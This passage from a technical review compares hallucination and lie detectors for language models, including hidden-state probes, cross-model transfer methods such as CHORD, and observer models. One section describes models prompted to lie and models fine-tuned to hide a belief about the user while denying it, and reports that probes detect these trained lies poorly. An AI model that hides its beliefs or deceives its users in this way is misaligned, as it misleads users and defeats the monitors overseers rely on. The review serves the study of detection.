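| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

Larger models start with fewer errors, but their error rate rises by a larger proportion as an answer goes on. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model. The table doesn't support Chakrabarti's broad conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. At the end of its answers, the 32B model is still more accurate than the 4B model, and about as accurate as the 4B model is at the start.

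Part of the trend is an artifact of the models' different starting rates. A low starting rate makes the same change look larger in relative terms, and a very high one leaves little room for a rise. On biographies, 97% of the 0.6B model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its rate could hardly get worse. The slope of the logistic regression is a fairer measure because the starting rate affects it less. On LongFact++, the slope rises from 0.40 at 0.6B to 1.00 at 4B, then dips to 0.81 at 14B and reaches 1.14 at 32B. The models from 4B up therefore decay faster than the smallest one, but the slope does not increase steadily between 4B and 32B.

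Errors also tend to follow one another. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-8B made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 74% and 80%. Some of this clustering could come from difficult subtopics, where several claims in a row are likely to be wrong. But when Chakrabarti used a larger model from the same family to adjust the choice of words, the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. This suggests that later errors depend partly on the model's earlier word choices.

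#### Which detectors miss the later errors

The abstract describes this failure as "invisible to the model itself", but the experiment behind that phrase tested only semantic entropy, so it doesn't show that other internal signals would miss the failure too. The experiment used four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, and compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that came straight after it. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. For the 8B model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167.

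Lower average semantic entropy on unsupported claims late in an answer makes a detector with a fixed threshold less likely to flag them. But the comparison leaves out supported claims. If those have even lower semantic entropy late in an answer, the detector can still rank the unsupported claims above them. Computing AUROC separately for each part of the answer would show whether it does.

Chakrabarti also gives a mathematical argument. Let *p* be the model's probabilities for the next token and *q* those of a stronger model, and define the disagreement on a token as δ = log *p* − log *q*. Averaging over the tokens that the first model might choose gives

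average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, depends on the stronger model's probabilities, so a detector that uses only *p* can't calculate it. At the first unsupported claim, the model's entropy and the risk both jump. The entropy falls halfway back within one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to fall that far.

This argument doesn't rule out a trained probe. A probe can't calculate the variance either, but it can learn any pattern in the hidden states that tends to accompany unsupported claims. Chakrabarti says the argument covers EigenScore, but didn't test it or any hidden-state probe. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the experiments also don't cover models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study is a good reason to report a probe's accuracy separately for the beginning and end of long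 answers, but it isn't evidence that probes fail on them.

### Lie detection up to a trillion weights

The one broad test of hidden-state probes on much larger models concerns lying. A model lies when it states something false that it believes to be false. A hallucinating model may not know the truth, or may have learned a falsehood, so a detector that works on lies may not work on hallucinations. The results are still indirect evidence of whether probes can detect any truth-related signal in very large models.

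Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models, from 2B to about a trillion weights. About a dozen have more than 100B. For each model, they kept the TriviaQA questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it either to be honest or to lie. They used 128 prompts, some of which also told the model to keep denying the lie if challenged.

Two of the detectors read hidden states. The Apollo probe learns from true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the hidden state at its yes-or-no answer. Cooney and colleagues refitted both probes for each model. They report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. Grouping the models by their scores on the intelligence index gives these averages:

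| Intelligence index | Models | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 19 to 39 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 42 to 46 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 47 to 54 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Detection generally improved with capability. The study tested two probes, a detector based on token probabilities, and a language model that read the subject model's written reasoning. For these four detectors, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the probes' scores seem to stop rising among the most capable models. On Kimi K2.6, which has the highest index score, the Apollo probe scored 0.84 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.73. The top group has only five models, so this could be chance or a peculiarity of the Kimi models, but it is a reason not to assume that detection will keep improving in more capable models.

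Cooney and colleagues also kept only questions that the model could answer, which excluded the errors that matter most for hallucination, those from ignorance and misconceptions. A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying, so an ideal lie detector wouldn't flag the answer. The probes may also detect the instruction to lie, which is part of the text the model has processed but is absent when a model hallucinates.

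#### Models trained to hide what they believe

The probes did much worse when the lying came from training instead of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27B Qwen models into 13 versions with hidden beliefs or habits. One version was trained to assume that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked about the user's gender, its answer is that it has no information. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

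| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. It scored many lies above honest answers, but the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, and that threshold was in the wrong place. A better threshold would recover only some of the lost accuracy.

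Training isn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt, the Apollo probe again scored about 0.50, so it seems to handle this kind of lie badly whether the lie is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning reduced its accuracy. The judge that read the models' written reasoning scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the examples.

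All 13 versions came from 27B models, so the drop isn't evidence of how size affects detection. It does show that good results on one kind of falsehood may not carry over to another, even in the same base model. For the same reason, results on prompted lies may not predict how well probes would detect hallucinations in a trillion-weight model.

### Closed models

Outside researchers can't run these white-box tests on closed models. A company that sells access to a model typically returns its text and sometimes a few token probabilities, but not its hidden states, attention weights or router choices. Independent evidence therefore extends only to the most capable models whose weights are public.

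The developers can run such tests. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic publication in which Wang and colleagues found that probes similar to Apollo performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That result also concerns lying, and one model isn't enough to tell whether capability or something particular to Claude caused it. Outsiders can have an open observer model judge a closed model's answers, but that doesn't test the closed model's hidden states.

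## Applying a fitted detector to a different model

Developers normally need new labels and training to use a detector on a different model. Reusing a fitted detector unchanged would avoid this, but it fails between separately trained models. It can work between a model and its fine-tuned versions. There is also some evidence that a detector trained on several models at once can work on a model it was not trained on.

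### Why the weights don't carry over

A probe fitted to one model's hidden states can fail on another's, even if the shorter vectors are padded with zeros to match in length, because the two models may store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. In model A, correct answers lie near (0, 0) and false ones near (1, 0), so a probe with weights (1, 0) separates them. Model B stores the same information in the second number, so its correct answers lie near (0, 0) and its false ones near (0, 1). The probe gives both of model B's groups a score of about 0 and can't separate them.

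The same thing can happen in thousands of dimensions. In a Llama-style model, someone could rotate every hidden state and adjust the weight matrices to compensate, and every token probability would stay the same. Training therefore has no need to give two models the same axes. If a rotation *R* turns each hidden state *h* into *Rh*, the correct probe direction turns from *w* into *Rw*. For a random rotation in *d* dimensions, the cosine between *w* and *Rw* has

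expected value = 0, standard deviation = 1/√*d*

With *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the old direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose that the scores of correct and hallucinated answers form two bell curves with the same width, and that their centres are *s* widths (standard deviations) apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

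where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 has *s* = 1.81. If the noise is equally large in every direction, a cosine of 1/64 shrinks *s* to 0.028 and the AUROC to 0.51. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a transferred probe could stray further from 0.5 in either direction.

Deng and colleagues tested transfer between three models whose hidden states have the same length: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained SAPLMA, a semantic entropy probe and a mean-shift probe on each model, using questions from seven benchmarks. All three detectors worked well on the model they were trained on and fell close to chance on the other two. The vectors needed no padding, so a mismatch in their length can't explain the failure.

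The near-chance scores of 0.47 to 0.52 mentioned at the start come from a separate test on five pairs of models. Two pairs stayed within a family, Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-8B, so sharing a developer and a name was not enough for transfer. However, the test could have missed related axes in two models because of how Deng and colleagues padded the hidden states. They spread each hidden state evenly over 8,192 slots and filled the gaps with zeros. The 3B Llama's 3,072 numbers go into slots 1, 3, 6, 9, 11, 14 and so on, while the 8B model's 4,096 numbers go into every odd slot. Half of the 8B model's numbers therefore land in slots that were always zero during the detector's training.

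### Models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and often changes them only slightly, so most of the axes should remain. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, moving detectors between Llama-2-7B and Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of it.

They studied hallucinations on questions the model could answer, meaning that at least four of five sampled answers were right. In one dataset, each question came with a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge. For example, if the passage said that a human cell has 2 chromosomes, they labelled the model as hallucinating when it preferred the true number, 46, to the number in the passage. In the other dataset, the prompt began with three wrongly answered questions, and they counted a hallucination if these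 examples made the model rank the correct answer lower.

The detectors were linear classifiers that read the model's internal vectors before it answered. Those trained on Goat beat chance at every layer of Llama-2 on the passage questions, but they were much less accurate than detectors trained on Llama-2. Results were similar when detectors trained on Llama-2 were applied to Goat.

Some of this loss may come from changes in the model's behaviour rather than in the axes. On the passage questions, 63% of the labelled cases were hallucinations for Llama-2 but 29% for Goat. Simhi and colleagues balanced the two classes before training and testing, but a transferred detector was still tested on different errors from those it was trained on.

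Transfer worked much better in a later study of true and false statements. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-following version. The table shows accuracy on the instruction-following model's hidden states.

| Statements about | Probe trained on the instruction-following model | Probe trained on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 95.9% | 95.8% |
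| Spanish–English translations | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Classes of animals | 99.1% | 98.9% |

The base model's probe did about as well as the native one on two datasets and better on the other two. The paper reports that transfer worked similarly well for Llama-3.1-8B. It leaves out a third version of Mistral-7B, which performed at chance on these datasets.

The two studies are compatible because their tasks differed in difficulty. A statement about a city is true or false regardless of the model, so its label stays the same after fine-tuning. Simhi and colleagues used labels that depended on each model's own behaviour, which fine-tuning had changed. A developer who fine-tunes a model could therefore test the old probe on some newly labelled answers before training another. The same reasoning suggests that a probe should still work after quantization, which also starts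 from the original weights, but the quantization studies described earlier didn't test this.

### Training one detector on several models

Deng and colleagues propose CHORD, a detector meant for models with no common ancestor. A developer trains it on labelled answers from several source models, then applies it to a target model without any labelled answers from that model. The idea is that relations between parts of a hidden state may carry over between models even when the raw numbers don't.

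CHORD first pads every hidden state to 8,192 numbers, as described above. It takes the hidden states of three tokens from late in the answer at three middle layers and cuts each state into 64 blocks of 128 numbers. The resulting 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 blocks become the nodes of a graph. A trained matrix turns each block into a vector of 256 numbers, and CHORD adds trained vectors that mark the block's layer, token and position within the hidden state.

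Every node is connected to every other node and to itself, which makes 331,776 directed pairs. For each pair, a small network computes an edge vector from five inputs: the differences in layer, token and block position, the cosine between the two node vectors, and the distance between them. An attention mechanism like the one inside a language model then uses these edges. The score that decides how much node *u* draws on node *v* is

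score(*u*, *v*) = *q*(*u*) · [*k*(*v*) + *a*(*u*, *v*)] / √64

where *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors and *a*(*u*, *v*) comes from the edge. The edge also changes the information that passes from *v* to *u*. After two rounds, CHORD pools the nodes into one vector, and a small classifier turns this into a probability that the answer is truthful.

The training procedure imitates the switch to a new model. At each step, it sets one source model aside at random and makes two trial updates using the others. One update reduces the ordinary classification loss. The other reduces that loss plus 0.1 times an auxiliary loss, which another small network computes from the pooled vectors. Both trial versions then classify answers from the model that was set aside, and the auxiliary network learns to minimise

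tanh(loss after the update with the auxiliary term − loss after the update without it)

If the two losses are 0.57 and 0.60, the result is about −0.03, so the auxiliary term helped on the held-out model. The last 10% of training uses all the source models together. Deng and colleagues discard the auxiliary network after training.

### Results on an unfamiliar family

Deng and colleagues tested CHORD on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. To test it on a Llama model, for example, they trained it only on Qwen and Ministral models. The seven benchmarks covered factual questions, reading, mathematics, programming and tool calls. Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o compared most of them with reference answers. Saying "I don't know" counted as truthful.

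The table gives the average AUROC over the seven benchmarks. InterrogateLLM, the best of the methods that need no training, prompts the model to reconstruct the question from its answer and measures how close the reconstruction is to the original.

| Target model | CHORD | InterrogateLLM | SAPLMA, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.806 | 0.716 | 0.521 |
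| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.803 | 0.709 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.808 | 0.715 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.521 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.788 | 0.709 | 0.518 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.796 | 0.711 | 0.509 |

CHORD had the highest score in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over InterrogateLLM was largest on tool calls (0.86 to 0.74) and smallest on programming (0.73 to 0.69). Both methods scored higher on larger Llama models, so the improvement with size probably comes partly from their answers being easier to judge, not only from better transfer.

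The gap between CHORD and SAPLMA is weak evidence of how good CHORD is, because SAPLMA was never designed for transfer. Deng and colleagues padded the hidden states so that SAPLMA would run at all, and they note that the padding isn't meant to align the models' coordinates. InterrogateLLM is a fairer baseline. The most useful comparison for a developer would be with a probe refitted on the target model's own labelled answers, but the main results don't include one, so they can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by not labelling new answers.

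Some of the scores also vary less than expected. The programming benchmark has fewer than 1,000 problems, and the test split is 10% of them, so each score should come from fewer than 100 answers. With so few answers, scores for detectors performing at chance should vary widely, but all 32 programming scores for the four transferred detectors lie between 0.470 and 0.504. The test may have included more answers than the description implies, or the scores may be averages over many runs. Until this is explained, CHORD's overall lead is more reliable than small differences between its scores.

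In a related experiment, Deng and colleagues kept the model the same but trained detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The standard trained detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, compared with about 0.50 to 0.52 on an unfamiliar model family, and CHORD averaged 0.78. Both results are better than the 0.50 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe averaged on new datasets, perhaps because a detector trained on six varied benchmarks relies less on clues specific to one. No experiment changed both the model and the benchmark, the situation a developer would face when adopting a new model for a new task.

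### Why CHORD transfers is unclear

Deng and colleagues attribute CHORD's success to its use of relations. One kind of relation should survive a change of axes, since rotating two hidden states together preserves the distance and angle between them. But CHORD compares blocks of 128 numbers, and a general rotation mixes numbers from different blocks, so the distances between blocks may change.

The results of a simpler detector, which Deng and colleagues tested before building CHORD, are even harder to explain. It computes the distances between tokens' hidden states and uses them as weights in an average of those states. With two tokens, this is the ordinary average. With more tokens the weights can differ, but the result is still expressed in the model's own axes. If every hidden state rotates, the average rotates too, so a classifier trained on one model should fail on another for the same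 reason as an ordinary probe. Deng and colleagues nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 across the five pairs of models, and 0.69 to 0.73 for a version that uses layers, tokens and blocks together.

CHORD's average AUROC over all models and benchmarks fell from 0.804 to 0.708 without relational attention, and to 0.727 when ordinary training replaced the procedure that sets models aside. InterrogateLLM averaged 0.715, so CHORD seems to need both parts for a clear advantage over it. But CHORD without relational attention still did far better than the standard probes, so relations can't fully explain its advantage over them.

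Unaligned axes may not be the only obstacle. One of the transferred detectors, LapEigvals, treats attention weights as a graph and summarises the graph by its eigenvalues. These don't depend on the axes of the hidden states, yet LapEigvals averaged only 0.50 on unfamiliar model families. Models may differ in how their attention patterns relate to errors, or the averaging needed to compare models with different numbers of heads may have removed the signal.

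Counting "I don't know" as truthful could also have raised CHORD's accuracy. Refusals tend to look alike across models, so a detector could gain accuracy by learning to recognise them, without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reporting results without refusals, as Li and colleagues do in OpenHalDet, would show the size of this effect.

### What CHORD requires

CHORD needs labelled answers from the source models instead of the new model. Deng and colleagues used five or six source models for each test and put 80% of each benchmark's questions in the training set. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, five source models would write 40,000 training answers in total, all of which need grading. This work is worthwhile only if the finished detector is used on several later models.

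CHORD takes more computation than a linear probe, mainly because it handles so many pairs of nodes. A rough count from the published dimensions gives about 125 billion multiplications per answer, about as many as an 8B model uses to write 16 tokens. A linear probe on the same model needs 4,096 multiplications. CHORD still takes much less computation than methods that sample ten extra answers, such as semantic entropy and EigenScore, which scored lower in these tests.

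A developer would still have to choose a threshold for the new model, because one set on the source models could flag too many or too few answers if the new model's scores are generally higher or lower. The main results include only AUROC, so they don't show how well a threshold set on the source models works on a new one.

### Moving between sizes

Deng and colleagues tested transfer across model sizes by dividing their eight models into small (3B and 8B), medium (14B) and large (35B and 70B) groups. They trained CHORD on one group and tested it on another, in all six directions. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.766, when trained on small models and tested on large ones, to 0.785 in the opposite direction. This test comes closer than holding out a whole family to showing whether transfer is easier between a small model and its larger relatives.

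These groups mix model families, and the small group has four models while the other two have two each. The difference between directions therefore isn't good evidence that larger models make better sources.

The results suggest that including a smaller model from the target's family among the source models is no great advantage. Transfer from the small group (two Llama models and Qwen3-8B) to the large group (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) averaged 0.766. On the same two targets, CHORD averaged 0.819 when its training included no model from the target's family. However, that version learned from more source models, some of them larger, which may have mattered more than whether they belonged to the target's family. A clean test would train on one size of a family, test on another, and compare the result with transfer from an unrelated model of the same size.

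### Mapping one model's hidden states onto another's

Another approach is to learn how the axes of two models correspond. A developer could run the same texts through the old and new models, save each pair of hidden states, *a* from the old model and *b* from the new one, and find the matrix *M* that minimises

Σ ‖*a* − *Mb*‖²

The old probe, with weights *w*, can then score the new model's hidden states after *M* has translated them:

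*w* · (*Mb*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *b*

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new model, with weights *M*ᵀ*w*. If the old model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the new model's has 8,192, *M* has about 33.6 million entries, but the new probe has only 8,192 weights. Least squares gives the same weights if the developer skips *M* and regresses the old probe's scores directly on *b*. A linear mapping therefore amounts to training a new probe to reproduce the old one's scores. This requires no new correctness labels, but without regularisation it requires at least 8,192 texts to determine the weights.

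The new probe would also inherit the old one's mistakes. The old probe's scores depend on what the old model learned in training, so they may be wrong on subjects that only the new model has learned. The new model may make errors that were rare in the old model's answers.

Such a mapping can work only if the two models arrange the same examples in similar ways. Deng and colleagues measured this by finding each example's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counting how many appeared in both lists. They compared examples using dot products, which don't change under rotation, so two models could have the same neighbours even if their axes differed. With raw hidden states, an average of 0.3 to 1.1 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.02 expected by chance. Some of this overlap reflects the mix of seven benchmarks, since two mathematics problems are likely to be closer to each other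 than to a tool call. But even if every neighbour came from the same benchmark as the example, with about 1,000 questions, chance would produce only about 0.1 matches.

The models therefore share some structure, but most of the neighbours differ. Each model had written its own answers, which may have lowered the overlap. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues on whether representations of concepts transfer between language models, but they didn't include a learned mapping among their baselines. Testing one would show whether a plain probe is enough once the mapping has aligned the axes, without CHORD's extra components.

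## Using one model to check another model's answers

A developer can avoid mismatched hidden states by having the same observer model read every answer. The developer can then switch to another answering model, even a closed one, without changing the detector. Belikova and Rykov classify detectors partly by whether they can move to a separate model in this way.

*Grounding Probes* describes a simple way to check answers based on a source. A frozen observer model processes the source passages, question and answer once as a single text, without generating any text itself. The method averages the answer tokens' hidden states at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, and passes these to a logistic regression.

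The probe still depends on the observer. *Grounding Probes* did not test whether a probe fitted on one observer works on another, but predicts that it would not, because the two sets of hidden states are unaligned. That would fit the failures of direct transfer that Deng and colleagues found. Changing the observer requires no new labels, however, because the labels belong to the texts. A developer can run the same texts through the new observer and refit the probe, which took 14 to 50 minutes on one A100 graphics card.

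During development, the researchers accidentally fitted probes at one numerical precision and ran them at another, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. This is a reason to recheck a probe after compressing the model it reads, although it wasn't a controlled test of quantization.

### Answers written from memory

Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for each of five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B), using only that model's answers. When they used each model and its detector to check the other models' long answers, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score for checking a model's own answers.

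Larger observers did better whichever model had written the answers, and every observer did better on answers written by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's answers include true facts that a small observer hasn't learned, so the observer can't identify them as true. They also point out that larger observers had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage. The number of labels may also have contributed. In the main experiments, each Llama model supplied 8,000 long answers for training and each of the other three models supplied 2,000. If the cross-model test used the same numbers, the 70B observer trained on four times as many long answers as the 24B observer.

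In a related test, the Mistral observer's AUROC changed by no more than 0.02 when it was trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers instead of Mistral's own. A developer could therefore label one model's answers and use them to train several observers.

Mrykhin and Malykh ran a similar test on TriviaQA, using their detectors with learned prompt vectors. They compared three sizes of Qwen3 with one another, and then the two larger sizes with Gemma 3 12B. The largest observer, Qwen3 32B, was usually the best for any given writer, while small observers did worse on answers from stronger writers. Each detector generally scored highest on its own model's answers, but it had also been trained on answers from that model, so the result doesn't prove that a writer's own hidden states are especially useful. Training every detector on answers from a mixture of writers would separate the effect of the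 training data from that of the hidden states.

The observer had no source to consult in either experiment. To judge whether a minor politician was born in 1874, an observer has to recall the date or find the claim implausible, so a larger model with more knowledge should have an advantage.

### Answers the observer can check against a source

Model size matters much less when the source is in the prompt. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven observers on RAGTruth. The table compares their AUROC values with those of *Grounding Probes*. The two studies used different test sets, so differences within a column are more informative than differences between columns.

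| Observer | Singh and colleagues | *Grounding Probes* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | not tested |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | not tested |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.814 | not tested |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.824 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 3B | not tested | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3 or 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.888 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.837 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | not tested | 0.894 |

The observer models that Singh and colleagues tested differ in size by a factor of 18, but their scores differ by only 0.023. The researchers call it striking that the 3B Llama beat the 8B, but it did so by only 0.005. With about 2,260 test answers, the margin of error on each score is nearly 0.02, so this is weak evidence that the smaller model is better.

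Singh and colleagues' method may also hide differences between observers. It combines hundreds of measurements of each observer's attention and hidden states with three that are the same for every observer: the score of a separate hallucination detector called HHEM, the length of the answer relative to the source, and the word overlap between the two. The classifier can rely on these three when the observer is weak. Singh and colleagues report that attention measurements account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers, but those measurements make up 85% to 96% of the inputs, depending on the observer, so they would have about that share if every input mattered equally.

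*Grounding Probes* uses no such shared inputs, and its scores still differ by only 0.015 between 3B and 14B. Size may therefore have little effect because the source is in the prompt, so the observer compares two texts instead of recalling a fact.

Even when the observer has the source text, its size may still matter for errors that take some reasoning to notice. *A Single Direction of Truth* tested observers on short stories whose last sentence might contradict something earlier, such as a bald man going for a haircut. Gemma-2 9B had an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75, and the 27B version reached 0.84, although both had all the facts they needed in the text. If half the endings were contradictory, flagging all of them would give 0.67. On news summaries with invented details, the 9B model scored 0.98, so a larger model could hardly do better. A direct test would score the same answers with the same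 observers, with and without the source.

The probe's regularisation can reverse the effect of model size. When *Grounding Probes* fitted the full hidden states with a standard software setting, AUROC fell from 0.851 at 3B to 0.810 at 7B and 0.801 at 14B. Reducing the hidden states to 512 numbers produced the rising scores in the table, and stronger regularisation worked about as well. The larger models' longer hidden states had made it easier for the probe to memorise its 15,090 training answers. This makes it more likely that weak regularisation, rather than model size, limited the performance of Mrykhin and Malykh's plain probe on the larger Qwen3 models.

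### Why these RAGTruth scores are so high

These results are far above the near-chance scores that supervised probes got on RAGTruth in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's controlled comparison. But those probes were apparently also reading other models' answers, so the gap doesn't show that a model is better at checking another model's answers than its own.

A more likely explanation is the number of labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400 training answers, and their layer-difference probe had to fit 49,164 numbers per answer, more than 100 for every label. Singh and colleagues' best classifier had 10,563 training answers, and *Grounding Probes* had 15,090. When *Grounding Probes* used cross-validation on 5,000 answers, AUROC was only 0.73 to 0.80, although other settings may have differed too.

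The observer studies also included RAGTruth's data-to-text answers, so their detectors could use the task shortcut. But the probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-text alone, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. The shortcut therefore can't explain most of their accuracy.

The kind of training data matters as well. *Grounding Probes* also trained probes on up to 428,619 question-answer pairs without sources, labelled by their overlap with a reference answer. These probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They also differed from the others in layer, precision and regularisation, but the result suggests that more labels don't help much if they come from a different task.

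Singh and colleagues' scores may be slightly inflated because their training and test answers may share sources. RAGTruth contains six answers to each prompt, one from each writer, and Singh and colleagues split 15,090 of these answers into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. If they split them at random, a test answer's source had a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of also appearing in training. *Grounding Probes* avoided this overlap by using RAGTruth's separate test set.

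Both methods lost accuracy on new data. Singh and colleagues' observers scored 0.73 to 0.77 on AggreFact, which has longer sources and was not in their training data. Their balanced accuracy there was 67% to 70%, below the 75% of MiniCheck, a text-only fact-checking model. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck's AUROC was 0.66, far below that of the probes in *Grounding Probes*. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering but fell to 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

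### Writers the probe has not seen

*Grounding Probes* applied a single probe to the answers of all six RAGTruth writers. The table gives the results with the 14B observer.

| Writer | Answers hallucinated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |

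The average is 0.857, lower than the 0.894 for all answers combined, because a detector scores higher on the combined set by recognising which answers come from error-prone models. The two lowest scores are for the GPT models, but GPT-4's result is based on only 42 hallucinated answers. The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At the default of 0.5, the probe's F1 score was 0.76 overall but only 0.40 on each GPT model's answers.

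All six writers were also in the training data, so these scores don't show how the probe would handle a new one. *Grounding Probes* therefore refitted the probe with one writer left out, using three controls:

- With the amount of training data held constant, leaving out a writer changed the average AUROC by less than 0.005. However, the training data still contained the same prompts, answered by the other five writers.
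- Removing those prompts as well lowered AUROC by 0.003 on average. For individual writers, the change ranged from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013.
- Leaving out a writer also changes how many answers the others contribute. A separate run measured this effect at only 0.001, so it wasn't hiding a large loss.

The paper concludes that the probe's score drops by at most about 0.02 when it checks answers from a model it wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on one model's style, but all six models date from 2023, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

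Singh and colleagues also report separate scores for the six writers, but these can't support the same conclusion. Their processed data didn't record which writer produced each answer, so they divided the test set into artificial groups of 377 answers and labeled each group with a writer's name.

### Finding where an error begins

An observer model might also locate the token where a hallucination starts. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to label each token as the onset of a hallucination, its continuation or neither. They tested whether the 1.7B-parameter SmolLM2 could find onsets in Mistral-7B's RAGTruth answers as well as Mistral could from its own hidden states.

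Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens, or 0.48%, were onsets. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore used the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores about 0.005. Three of their classifiers included a conditional random field, which penalises impossible sequences such as a continuation without an onset.

| Classifier | Mistral-7B on its own answers | SmolLM2-1.7B as observer |
|---|---|---|
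| Network that judges each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with random field | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and random field | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with random field | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer scored highest, at 0.242 compared with 0.221 for Mistral, but self-detection did better with the two simplest classifiers. In practice, the two best detectors performed almost identically. Their reported precision and recall correspond to 11 correct onsets among 25 flagged tokens for the observer and 12 among 29 for Mistral, and both missed about four-fifths of the onsets. Gupta and Buscaldi ran each classifier once and call the evidence preliminary.

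The advantage was larger when Gemma 2 2B checked SmolLM2's answers. Gemma scored 0.471, while SmolLM2 scored 0.362 on its own answers. That test had 265 onsets, but Gemma is also the more capable model. Together, the results suggest that a model isn't necessarily the best detector of its own errors, though they don't show that an outside observer is generally better.

### What an observer's score measures

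If two models give the same answer to the same question, one because it learned the fact and the other by guessing, a third model checking their answers must score both the same because it receives identical text. It can judge whether the answer is plausible or supported by the source, but not whether the model that wrote it was uncertain. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal signals show when that model is hallucinating.

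This could help or hurt detection. An observer that knew the right hockey team could have caught LLaMA-7B's repeated Stanley Cup mistake. But if a writer guesses an obscure date that the observer doesn't know either, the writer's own hidden states may be more useful.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own hidden states hold information that another model's hidden states lack. Using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's hidden states, and others read those of one of the other two models.

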